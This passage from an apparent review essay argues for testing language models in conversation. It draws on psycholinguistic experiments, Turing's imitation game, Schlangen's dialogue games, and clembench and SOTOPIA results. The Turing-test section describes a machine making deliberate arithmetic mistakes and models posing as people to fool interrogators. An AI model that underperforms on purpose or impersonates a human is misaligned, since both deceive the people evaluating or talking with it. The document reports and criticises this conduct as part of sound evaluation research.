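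Overhearers who could stop and start a tape as often as they liked did no better, so the pace of the conversation probably doesn't explain their difficulty, even though a director goes to the next figure as soon as the matcher has found the current one. They more likely had trouble because the director and matcher had settled on a way of seeing each figure that made sense to the two of them. Different people in the experiment called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale" and "the stretched-out stop sign". Unlike an overhearer, a matcher who can't see a whale can ask where its tail is.

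This finding supports the second premise less directly than it seems to. The overhearers were much like the matchers and would presumably have done about as well in their place. They had no opportunity to ask questions, but the experiment doesn't show that they lacked an ability. The comparison with benchmarks is also loose, because a model is normally the addressee of the prompt it answers, not an overhearer.

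Overhearers can also benefit from other people's interaction. Fox Tree found in 1999 that people identified tangrams more accurately after overhearing a dialogue about them than a monologue, and Catchpole replicated the result. The matcher may ask the question that the overhearer would have asked, or suggest a second way of seeing the figure. Some of the benefit of interaction is therefore available to someone who only reads the transcript, which is encouraging for systems that learn from recorded conversations.

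Speakers seem to know that overhearing a conversation is different from taking part in it. In an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), directors worked with one matcher and then with a new one. They used the fewest words when the new matcher had sat beside them as a silent participant in the earlier conversation, and somewhat more when the new matcher had watched on a monitor from another room. They used the most with matchers who had heard the conversation without seeing the figures, or who had been absent.

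Memory shows a similar difference. In the 2024 study *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled 60 conversations after a short delay. Overhearers remembered less than speakers and addressees did, and were less accurate about who had said what. But the overhearers were playing computer chess while they listened. This is realistic, since people who overhear a conversation are often doing something else, but some of the difference may be due to distraction.

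Some older findings are less reliable than they seem. In 1982, Kraut and colleagues had people watch a film and describe its plot to a listener who, depending on the condition, could respond freely, only in single words, or not at all. With more feedback, speakers gave better descriptions and listeners retold the story better. But Catchpole points out that the speakers always believed their listeners could respond freely. A speaker who asks whether something is clear and hears nothing may conclude that the listener is confused, so the experiment may have measured the effect of misleading silence as well as missing feedback.

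### Building from instructions

Clark and Krych avoided this problem by telling speakers in advance when nobody would be there to respond. In their experiment with 76 Stanford students, a director explained to a builder how to make ten small Lego models that only the director could see. Each model had six to eight blocks and didn't resemble anything familiar. Some pairs talked while the director watched the builder's blocks. Others talked with a low barrier hiding the blocks from the director. In a third group, directors recorded their instructions, and builders followed the tape in a later session, when they could pause and rewind it.

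| | Talking, blocks visible | Talking, blocks hidden | Recorded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build |
| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |

Talking made the big difference to accuracy. The recorded instructions led to errors in about one block in eight, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the pairs who talked without seeing the blocks. When pairs who talked made a mistake, it was always a single misplaced block.

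Seeing the blocks mainly saved time. A director called Doris asked for a short blue block, saw her partner Betty pick one up, and told her where to put it. Betty put it there, having said nothing, and Doris went straight on to the next block. When the barrier hid the blocks, another pair, David and Ben, took seven turns over one block, because Ben kept describing where things were so that David could confirm it. In one of the block models, which Clark and Krych timed in detail, pairs spent 21% of their time on this sort of checking when the blocks were hidden and 5% when they were visible. Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

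A typed conversation about something the model can't see is most like the condition with the barrier. Pairs did so well in that condition that it suggests a test can capture most of what conversation adds to accuracy without a shared view of the task. Such a test would miss much of the time savings, which matter more for assistants that can watch a user's screen.

Clark and Krych think the recorded instructions failed mainly because the directors gave poor instructions, not because the builders couldn't keep up. They took the tape with the worst result, mistakes in all ten models, and gave it to a second builder, who got nine wrong. This is only one tape, and the worst one, so it can't show how much of the 39% was the directors' fault. But their explanation is plausible. Builders stopped or rewound the tape almost eight times per model on average, so they had time to think, but they couldn't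 learn which way a block faced by rewinding if the director hadn't said.

Benchmarks usually give the model something like the builder's job, but most of the trouble in the Lego experiment seems to have started with the director, the person giving instructions. A single-turn test of writing assembly instructions would cover the director's harder job, but the table suggests that a model could do badly on it and still be an excellent director in conversation.

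### How much people keep track of each other

Clark explains these results by saying that people keep track of their common ground and design what they say for a particular partner. Other psychologists think that people do this much less than he supposes.

Horton and Keysar found in 1996 that speakers who weren't in a hurry took account of what their listener could see when describing an object, but speakers under time pressure did not. Keysar and colleagues later found something similar in listeners. They put objects on a set of shelves so that the listener could see all of them but the director, who gave the instructions, could not. When the director asked for "the small candle", listeners often looked first at an even smaller candle that only they could see, and sometimes reached for it. They knew enough to rule out that candle, but did not always do so in time.

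In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues found that even pronunciation depends on what the speaker knows. People tend to say a word less clearly after the first time. Speakers in this study did so when naming a landmark on a map to a second listener who had not heard the first mention, and after a listener had told them that the landmark wasn't visible.

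Horton and Gerrig (2005) offer an explanation based on ordinary memory. They quote someone who described a picture to one partner as a black bird with white spots, looking down to the right, and to another as "the firecracker bird". They argue that speakers can achieve much the same effect without working out what each partner knows, because dealing with a partner brings back what the two of them said before. This would also explain mistakes, since a speaker might forget which partner knows the picture as the firecracker bird.

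If the memory account is right and people adapt largely by reusing expressions that worked earlier with the same partner, a scripted multi-turn test can check whether a model does the same. The script could establish "the ice skater" as the name for a figure, and testers could see whether the model uses it later. An interactive test is more useful for seeing how a model arrives at a name, as the director did when "the rabbit" didn't work.

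Catchpole describes a 2006 study by Pearson and colleagues in which people adopted a computer's choice of words more readily when the machine looked old-fashioned than when it looked sophisticated, although it behaved identically in both cases. They seemed to be making allowances for a partner they thought was limited. Anyone testing a model with human partners should therefore expect the way those partners talk to depend on what they believe about the model.

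These egocentric and memory-based accounts mainly explain how people adapt, and they are consistent with feedback being helpful. In some ways they make feedback more important. When a listener reaches for the wrong candle, the director says "no, the other one", and the mistake is fixed in a second or two. If people were very good at anticipating what their partners needed, the directors who recorded their instructions should have done much better.

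Feedback is only useful if people notice that something is wrong, though. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, had people chat and repeatedly crossed two unrelated conversations, so that participants received messages meant for somebody else. In both experiments, more than a quarter of the participants didn't notice. This is consistent with Clark's view that people aim only for enough understanding for current purposes, which in a casual chat may be very little. A Lego model gives people a much clearer sign that they have misunderstood. Still, asking a language model's conversation partner whether the conversation went well may miss such failures.

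### Writers who manage alone

Professional writers usually make themselves understood without immediate feedback, whereas the Lego directors were students improvising aloud. The students could study the model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but a professional writer of instructions would also have drafted, revised and perhaps added a diagram.

Writers do get feedback at other times, and it seems to help them. Traxler and Gernsbacher reported in the early 1990s that when writers received feedback, readers got better over successive rounds at identifying figures from the writers' descriptions. Hupet and Chantraine (1992) found that when people only believed they were writing to the same person each time, they used more one-word labels, but readers were no better at picking out the figures. Skilled writers seem to have learnt from earlier readers what the next one is likely to misunderstand.

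A language model may be more like a skilled writer than like a student with a tape recorder. Training on text that people wrote for unseen readers could teach it to write a clear answer for a stranger, but wouldn't necessarily teach it when to stop and ask a question.

### From people to models

People can show part of that skill in a single reply. In another experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student called Sam handed passers-by a photograph of four types of flower and asked "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out, 55% of people described it at once. When none did, only 15% described one, and the rest asked which flower Sam meant. A single-turn benchmark could include questions like Sam's and give credit for asking. Testing whether the model used the answer properly would take a second turn.

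The experiments with adults leave a gap in the evidence for a separate ability. Clark and Krych assigned some people to talk and others to record, and Schober and Clark's matchers and overhearers were also different people. This design is good for measuring the effect of a situation, but it can't show whether people who do well in one situation also do well in the other.

Children provide better evidence that conversation takes skills beyond knowing the language. Anderson and colleagues (1994) found that a substantial minority of 13-year-olds did no better than seven- and eight-year-olds at a communication task. The older children generally have a much larger vocabulary, so vocabulary alone evidently wasn't enough. But some of the 13-year-olds in that minority may have struggled with school tests too.

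In the Lego experiment, the recordings separated good directors from bad ones much better than the conversations did, which critics of single-turn benchmarks might not expect. Pairs who worked from recordings got between two and all ten models wrong, while no pair who talked without seeing the blocks got more than two wrong. The conversations showed less difference between directors because nearly everyone could manage once they had a partner to ask.

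Models lack people's long practice in conversation, so unlike people, they might vary more in conversation than on isolated questions. Many might answer isolated questions well, while only some recover well when a partner says "Uh". These experiments show that people understand each other better when they can respond, but only testing the same models in both settings can show whether those that do well on isolated questions do poorly in conversation.

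## From how language is used to how models should be tested

The experiments with people suggest that conversation requires something that isolated questions don't test, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to test models on it. According to the third premise of the argument from use, anyone who claims a model can use or understand language should test it on those abilities. The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. A company can test its model on BoolQ alone if it claims only that the model answers yes/no questions accurately, but it needs to test much more if it claims that the model understands English.

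### Turing's imitation game

Researchers had an interactive test for such broad claims long before they had benchmarks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

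The interrogator may ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one." The interrogator also asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

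Many critics dislike a test that rewards a machine for pretending. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern object in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that a machine has to invent a false identity to answer a question like "How tall are you?" They also think free conversation makes trickery easy, because people accept almost anything as a reply. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's game, judges had five minutes to decide, and the winning programs filled the time with jokes and canned small talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, all sides conceded that the entrants' designers aimed only to win the prize for the year's best competitor. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, quoted in Scientific American, answered "Something between 2 and 4" when asked how many legs an ant has.

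Levesque and colleagues, who criticized an interactive test, proposed going back to self-contained questions. A typical item is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so word order doesn't reveal the answer. They expected that access to a large collection of text wouldn't help much, but models trained on such collections have since solved these items. Like other benchmarks before it, this single-turn benchmark is no longer a useful test.

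Language models have also done well at Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then picked the one they thought was the person. Random guessing would have picked the program half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and in 36% when it was given no such persona. They picked GPT-4o, also without a persona, in 21% of its games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which they picked in 23%.

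Programs have also fooled many people in other versions of the game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a repeat with 15-minute games, in which two models with personas still passed, though by a narrower margin. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a simpler game with more than 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program. They guessed wrong in 40% of the chats with programs.

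These results are a poor measure of language ability. GPT-4o was far better than ELIZA at nearly any language task, and GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the slang. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Jones and Bergen value the game because it is flexible and interactive, but they describe it as measuring whether a system can replace a person without being noticed, and whether it can deceive. A fully interactive test can therefore still have poor construct validity as a test of understanding.

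Turing also describes a version of the game that needs no pretence. It leaves out the second player and is already used in oral exams to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The author says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so this oral exam is a better precedent for critics of single-turn benchmarks to cite than the imitation game.

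Schlangen likewise notes that players of dialogue games don't normally have to hide whether they are human. He warns against scoring a system only by how its partners felt about the conversation, because that would bring back the incentive to deceive. He recommends also measuring whether the players achieved their goal.

### Schlangen's argument

In a series of papers since 2019, David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, has argued for testing language in use. He is reacting to claims like the one in the name of GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By June 2023, the best model scored 91.3 on GLUE's harder successor, SuperGLUE, which includes BoolQ, while people scored 89.8. Schlangen remarks that either machines had achieved general language understanding or the tests had failed to capture it, and that most researchers had accepted the second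 explanation.

Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, spells out the reasoning that benchmark designers usually leave unstated. Being good at a task *T* requires a set of capabilities, *C_T*. Competent speakers have a set of capabilities, *C_L*, that they draw on whenever they use language. If *C_T* ⊆ *C_L*, meaning that competent speakers have every capability the task requires, then a model that does *T* well is a step towards modelling competent language use.

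This reasoning can fail in several ways. A model may do the task without the capabilities that people need for it. In visual question answering, for example, models could perform competitively on the first large dataset of questions about photographs without seeing the photographs. Designers may also describe the capabilities so loosely that their claims can't be proved wrong. In the extreme case, they say that a task requires the capability to do that task. Even when designers name a real capability, their task may exercise only a small part of it. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, concludes that the field has no theory of whether language competence divides into parts that a model could learn separately and then combine.

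Without such a theory, benchmarks rely on face validity, meaning that they look as though they measure the right thing. Question answering is an example, since it seems obvious that one has to understand a question to answer it. When models began to reach the top scores, researchers mostly responded by collecting more tests. In the talk *Understanding Understanding In General, and in Large Language Models*, Schlangen (2024) described this as a scattergun approach and asked whether understanding was supposed to be the sum of code, common sense, world knowledge, reading comprehension, maths and exams.

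Schlangen also contrasts benchmarks with intelligence tests, which give a standard task to someone who already functions in the world. Researchers used to train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, so a good score mainly showed that this kind of model could learn that dataset. He compares this to a school that raises its results by preparing pupils specifically for the test.

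That comparison is now partly out of date. Current models learn from huge general collections of text before anyone tests them, and people use them for all kinds of work. A defender of benchmarks could say that a model, like Steff, now has a background of everyday language use before the exam. But the evidence for that background is how well the model interacts with its users, which the defender would have to rely on without having measured it.

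The most distinctive part of the argument is about how a dataset is put together. Schlangen tells a story about someone assembling flat-pack furniture with a household robot. The person sends it to fetch the box cutter from the drawer in the other room, and it shouts back, "Which one, it's not in the one with the tools." Later the person looks at a screw, wondering whether it is the right type, and the robot says, "no, the other one". When the person asks for the torx, the robot hands it over and adds, "That's a torx then?"

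Single questions could test some of this, such as whether a model takes "can you pass me the torx?" as a request. But the robot asks about the drawer because it has already looked in the wrong one, and the answer will determine where it looks next. If it has learned what a torx is, it should also be able to use the word from then on. The items in a dataset are independent, so what a model does with one doesn't affect the next.

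A tester could paste the whole conversation into a prompt and ask for the robot's next line. That would supply the context, but the model would be continuing someone else's search and would get no feedback if it asked a bad question.

Schlangen proposes testing models with dialogue games, which are smaller activities that still have a goal but need less physical skill and less knowledge of the world than the furniture scene. The scene itself was far beyond the technology available in 2023, and it would not have isolated language ability, since a robot might understand perfectly and still drop the box cutter.

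### A map of language use and a model of the abilities

In his 2024 talk, Schlangen uses his two dimensions, interactivity and shared context, to map examples of language use:

| | Much shared context | Little shared context |
|---|---|---|
| **More interactive** | Family members talking face to face | Face-to-face talk in an institution, such as an office |
| **Less interactive** | A personal letter | Institutional writing, SuperGLUE |

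In the bottom right corner of the map, writers have to make everything clear in advance, because readers can't interrupt and may know little about the writer. Schlangen observed in 2023 that all the large general collections of tests belonged in this corner. He wants tests to cover the other corners too, but the map doesn't show how much weight to give each one. It also has no obvious place for an agent at a command line, which interacts constantly without talking to anyone.

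Schlangen faults benchmarks for not specifying what they measure, so he has to specify it himself. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* lists five kinds of knowledge that a participant in a conversation needs and four processes for applying and updating them. One of the five is called a "language model", meaning knowledge of a language, not a program like GPT-4.5. The table gives an example of each. The last column, which is not part of his model, lists a suggested simple test for each example.

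| Ability | Example | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the language | Connecting English sentences with what speakers mean by them | A single question |
| World model | Knowing which was too small in "I couldn't put the coat into the suitcase because it was too small" | A single question |
| Situation model | Noticing the tape on the table when someone says "Put the poster up on the wall" | A single question with a picture |
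| Discourse model | Working out who "he" is when the reply to "Is John coming to the party?" is "No, he's busy" | A single question that quotes both lines |
| Agent model | Knowing whether "It's late" accepts or declines an offer of coffee | A single question that says whether the person wants to stay awake |
| Incremental processing | Nodding while the other person is still talking | Live speech |
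| Conversational grounding | Asking which drawer, and using the answer | An interactive test |
| Incremental learning | Using "torx" correctly after hearing it once | A scripted multi-turn test |
| Multimodal grounding | Following a pointing finger | A picture or video |

Single questions can test all five kinds of knowledge, at least in simple cases. They can't easily test whether a model updates its representation of the situation, the discourse and the other person during a conversation. Of the four processes, typed conversation mainly adds tests of conversational grounding and some incremental learning.

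Schlangen draws the model from a large literature in linguistics and psychology, and he leaves open how engineers should build a system with these abilities. Because he names the abilities, researchers can argue about whether a given game tests, say, grounding. This improves on face validity, but naming an ability doesn't show that a game measures it. Testers would also need evidence of convergent validity, such as similar rankings of language models from two games meant to test the same ability.

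### Arguments from other premises

Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticise general benchmarks without assuming anything about conversation. Their title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. They think a finite dataset can't represent general ability any more than a museum can contain everything. As Schlangen summarises them, they also object that many language benchmarks confuse language ability with recall of facts about the world. Schlangen replies that a game's designer can control which facts the players need. A tester could also follow their advice by checking how well a model translates contracts, which is useful outside the test but requires no interaction.

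*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee et al., 2022) starts from how people use models. With writing assistants and code completion, a person accepts, rejects or changes what the model suggests. The paper therefore proposes evaluating the process as well as the final text, asking users as well as outside judges, and considering whether people enjoyed the work or felt that the result was their own. Its five tasks include solving crosswords and writing metaphors with a model's help. This argument is more direct than the argument from use because it doesn't depend on what human language is chiefly for. But it applies only where people work with a model in this way, and many requests to chatbots end after one answer.

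Ding and Tan, whose 2026 position paper draws on an earlier review of 126 sources, make a similar case for teaching assistants. They want evaluators to check whether an assistant explains its reasoning (transparency), behaves stably (consistency) and helps the learner improve the work over several turns (refinement). Only refinement clearly needs a conversation to test. A tester can measure consistency, for example, by rewording a question and comparing the answers. Ding and Tan report no experiment, so they don't show that current scores miss these qualities.

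Another argument concerns how models learn. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes a Flemish toddler who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving day care, and began saying it at home whenever leaving the room for a few minutes. The child had worked out from the situation that the phrase was a way of saying goodbye, but not that it was about the weekend. Further conversations would correct this. Beuls and Van Eecke think the lack of such experience explains several weaknesses of language models, and they want researchers to build systems that learn in interaction. Even if they are right, this has little bearing on testing, because a model that learnt only from text might still do well in conversation, and a test could show whether it does.

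### Objections

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments that critics dismissed as unlike real life. He argued that many experiments test a theory's predictions and are not meant to resemble anything outside the laboratory. One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with baby monkeys, which had a wire "mother" and a cloth one. According to the theory of the time, infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one provided the milk, which was evidence against the theory although wild monkeys never encounter such mothers.

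A benchmark item can test a claim in the same way. If a developer claims that a program knows how sizes work, a wrong answer about the trophy and the suitcase counts against the claim, even if the question is unnatural. Schlangen could accept this, because his complaint is that benchmarks seldom follow from a theory. Mook's defence doesn't cover using an exam score to predict how a model will deal with customers, since that is a conclusion about real life. The defence applies to dialogue games as much as to exams, since sorting tangrams is also an artificial task.

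A test can also predict a skill without resembling it. An eye chart predicts quite well who will be able to read road signs, though reading rows of unrelated letters is a different task. But opticians have evidence for that link, and the chart would stop working if patients memorised it. Any link between single-turn scores and conversational ability could weaken in the same way when developers train models on material that resembles the tests.

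Unlike exam scores, scores on interactive tests depend partly on the partner. When Jones and Bergen gave Llama 3.1 a persona, undergraduates took it for the human in 45% of games, while paid online participants did so in 65%. The model was the same, though the instructions differed slightly between the two groups. The partner matters even more in a cooperative game, because the best clue-giver can't win at Taboo with a hopeless guesser. Clark might say that joint success always belongs partly to the other partner, but someone choosing between two models needs to know what each model contributes. Testers can reduce the problem by giving every model the same partners or by averaging over many.

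Using many partners is expensive. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people to obtain 1,023 usable games, whereas researchers can test a new model on thousands of questions from a benchmark like BoolQ without recruiting anyone. Interactive tests are also harder to repeat. Two models may get the same opening message, but their replies will differ, so the rest of the test won't be quite the same.

Schlangen suggests a partial solution that uses simulated environments. In TEACh, one player tells another how to do household jobs such as fetching a potato. A tester can start a model partway through a recorded game, run its actions in the simulator and check whether they produce the right changes. Every model starts from the same point and doesn't have to copy the original player's moves to score well. But the instructions come from the recording, so the model can't ask its own questions and get answers.

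Designers also can't be sure that players will use the ability a game is supposed to test. In the game MeetUp, two people who can't see each other move through separate copies of a virtual building and have to end up in the same room. Schlangen and his colleagues designed it to encourage close collaboration, but players often found it easier for one to stand still and answer questions while the other searched. Designers could forbid this by giving the players fixed roles, but that would reduce the need to coordinate even further.

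A game may also leave out whatever makes conversation hard. In 1972 a program called SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange simulated toy blocks, and it seemed to understand what people said about them. The philosopher John Haugeland objected that its world contained nothing that required real understanding and barely resembled a playroom. Schlangen quotes this as a warning to himself. He proposes starting with simple games and gradually removing the restrictions, for example by moving from a fixed scene to a changing one and from typing to speech. This gives researchers a sensible order of work, but it doesn't show that a model that wins the simple games is any closer to helping with the furniture.

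## Tests built on the argument

Schlangen published his case for dialogue games in 2023, and his group at Potsdam released a working set of them the same year. Other researchers had similar ideas, and by July 2025 Schlangen and colleagues had listed 17 frameworks for testing language models with games and similar interactive tasks, though developers had recently updated only six. Those six include the Potsdam group's clembench, which uses small games that a program can score, and SOTOPIA, which uses open-ended social situations that need a judge.

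### Designing a dialogue game

Schlangen defines a dialogue game as a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a predetermined goal mainly by producing and understanding language. The definition covers Taboo and sorting tangrams, but also booking a train ticket. Schlangen suggests that even people who are only chatting share the broad aim of getting from the beginning of the conversation to its end.

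A designer first has to choose an environment, meaning what the players talk about. If the objects are unfamiliar, as tangrams are, the players have to do more grounding because they start without shared names for them. If the scene changes while they talk, they also have to keep updating their understanding of it.

The setting is how the players can interact, including whether they speak or type, see each other, and share a view of the objects. It also matters whether they know they will play together again, since partners build up personal common ground over repeated rounds.

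The last choices concern the game itself. Schlangen borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea that the rules of a game make its goal harder to reach than it needs to be. In Taboo, for example, the goal is to get somebody to say a word, and the rules forbid the easiest ways of doing it. The designer also decides who plays which role and whether the players know how they will be scored. Players who know that speed counts may guess before they have understood.

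Schlangen sorts games by their goals, although most games mix several types:

| Type of game | What the players mainly do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pick out the same object | Sorting tangrams into the same order |
| Information | Ask for and give facts | Booking a train ticket |
| Construction | Give and follow instructions for making something | Building a Lego model that only one player can see |
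| Navigation | Talk about places and routes | Meeting in the same room of a virtual building |
| Negotiation | Work out what the other player wants and reach a deal | Dividing up a set of items |
| Teaching | Learn something from the other player | Finding out what a torx is |

### How clembench runs a game

Two people can play Taboo once they have read the rules, but language models need something to give them the rules, pass on their messages and detect cheating. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) uses an ordinary program called the Game Master for this.

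In one recorded round, the Game Master sends the first player, Llama 3.3, a prompt that explains the game and gives the target word, "winter", and the forbidden words "cold", "snow" and "season". The prompt also says that every reply must begin with "CLUE:". The player describes the target as the time of year with the shortest days and lowest temperatures. The Game Master checks that the clue has the right form and contains no forbidden word, then sends it, with a separate explanation of the rules, to another copy of Llama 3.3 that has not seen the target. That copy replies "GUESS: Winter", and the game ends.

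If a player's reply doesn't have the required form, the Game Master can ask again. After a fixed number of failures it aborts the game. An aborted game is different from a lost one because the model hasn't managed to play. For example, a clue-giver who uses a forbidden word loses, but the game is aborted if the model keeps leaving out "CLUE:".

A completed round of Taboo scores 100 divided by the number of guesses, or zero if the guesser fails three times. Suppose the target is "ugly". The first clue describes something unpleasant to look at, and the guesser says "eyesore". The clue-giver then explains that the word describes a quality rather than a nuisance, and the guesser says "ugly". The round scores 50 because it took two guesses. A correct first guess would have scored 100, and a correct third guess 33.

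Under this formula, a pair gets full marks only if it never needs a second clue, which is the interactive part of Taboo. By August 2026, GPT-5.4 averaged 95 on 20 English rounds, so it must have guessed at least 18 of the words at the first attempt. As models improve, Taboo becomes more like a vocabulary test with one question and one answer.

Each game has its own quality score between 0 and 100. A model's overall result, its clemscore, is the share of games it completes multiplied by its average quality on those games. In English, for example, GPT-5.4 completed 98.1% of its games with an average quality of 93.6, which gives a clemscore of 91.8 (0.981 × 93.6).

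The clemscore therefore partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. That is a useful skill, but an overly strict Game Master can make a model look as if it can't do the task. In Clean Up, where two players have to sort objects into the right places, GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 languages but only 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, where no other model scored above 3. The researchers attribute a few such results to how the program reads replies, not to the models. In a game where one player tells another how to copy a picture, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45 in English and 98 in Estonian, though its English is presumably no worse than its Estonian.

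Some of the games are also less interactive than they sound. In the reference game, the first player sees three small grids of characters and describes one of them, perhaps as looking like a T. The second player sees the same grids, possibly in a different order, and picks one, which ends the game. The second player can't say "Uh", as a matcher did on hearing "the rabbit". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs criticised this arrangement in the literary model of reference.

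### Keeping track of what the partner knows

The private/shared game tests common ground more directly. The model plays a customer who answers a travel agent's questions about a trip, such as which class to book and where the journey starts. Between questions, the Game Master privately asks the model whether the agent already knows a particular detail, such as the travel dates. The right answer is yes only if the customer has already mentioned it.

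These are yes/no questions, so a model could get many right by luck. Chalamalasetti and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers that are right, and p_e is the share that would be right by chance. If the agent knows half of the items and the model always says no, both shares are 0.5 and kappa is 0. If the model is right 90% of the time, with yes and no equally common, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

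The game's quality score is the harmonic mean of kappa and the model's accuracy in filling in the form. A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model that loses track of what the agent knows can't make up for it by answering the agent well. If the model fills in the form perfectly and has a kappa of 0.8, the score is about 89.

GPT-4 scored 90.79 in 2023. Models that made mistakes nearly always treated something they had already told the agent as still private, an error that would make a person keep repeating things.

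The game has two weaknesses as a test of grounding. The designer fixes in advance what the customer has to tell the agent, so the game is close to a scripted multi-turn test. The model also has to answer direct questions about what its partner knows, whereas people in conversation have to use this knowledge without a reminder. The listeners who reached for a candle that only they could see would probably have answered correctly if asked whether the director could see it.

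### Scores since 2023

The first version of clembench had 250 rounds. GPT-4 led with a score of 59.48, followed by Claude 1.3 with 37.06 and GPT-3.5 with 37.02. None of the four open models scored above 5, mostly because they couldn't follow the rules. GPT-4 scored only 3.67 on Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. It completed every game but hardly ever found the word.

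Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspected that people would do nearly perfectly. Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) checked this in *clembench2024* by playing four of the games themselves, 10 to 15 rounds of each. They averaged 86.93, which they describe as an expert result because they knew the games well. The best model at the time, a newer GPT-4, scored 58.30 on the whole benchmark.

They also replaced the words and pictures in every game. The 19 models that had played both versions ranked similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the same order). This suggests that the benchmark measures skill at the games rather than familiarity with particular items. Some of the difference between the rankings may also come from corrections to the scoring rules.

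The latest published results are much higher. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) ran 14 games in 30 languages with nine models. In English, GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4. The best open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 68.2. The table compares English results on the four games that Beyer and colleagues played, counting aborted games as zero.

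| Game | GPT-4, 2023 | The researchers, 2024 | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 72 | 81 | 98 | 95 |
| Wordle | 4 | 72 | 56 | 64 |
| Copying a picture | 69 | 95 | 45 | 100 |
| Reference game | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The comparison is rough, because the items and some of the rules changed between versions. There is also no human score for the full set of 14 games, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 is better than people overall. But on these four games, GPT-5.4 is not far behind people the way GPT-4 was.

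Most of the games are now easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 scored 95 or more in nine of the 14 in English, including private/shared and a game in which two players find out by talking whether they have the same picture. Its lowest scores were 64 in Wordle and 65 in a game about how the rooms on a map connect, neither of which depends much on understanding another person. Codenames depends on it more, because the clue-giver has to find one word that will lead a partner to several words on a board. GPT-5.4 scored 86 in Codenames, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the month after Hakimov and colleagues published, so the gaps may already be smaller.

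The games still separate weaker models very well. In English, scores on private/shared ranged from 27 to 97. Some models also did much worse in some languages than in others. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 68.2 in English but only 30.4 in Irish, while GPT-5.4 scored 84.9 in Irish. Translating a game is fairly easy because nobody has to translate reference answers. In any language, a program with a suitable word list can check whether the players found the word.

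The games are also cheap because copies of a model play with each other. The 400 English rounds cost about $25 for GPT-5.4, whereas Jones and Bergen needed 284 people for their version of Turing's game. However, it is unclear how much the copies resemble a human partner.

The score in a two-player game depends on both players. In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested mixed pairs of models. When GPT-4 took the first role, which in Taboo means giving the clues, and GPT-3.5 took the second, the pair scored 55.61. With the roles swapped, the pair scored 42.39. A good clue-giver apparently helped a weaker guesser more than a good guesser helped a weaker clue-giver. This resembles the Lego experiment, where most of the trouble with recorded instructions seemed to come from the director.

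The clembench website has a public leaderboard, and its maintainers add new models continuously and new games less often. To keep distinguishing the best models by how well they converse, the leaderboard will need harder games that depend on a partner.

### SOTOPIA

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses situations closer to ordinary life. In one, somebody is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100, and somebody else is interested. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, but neither knows the other's goal.

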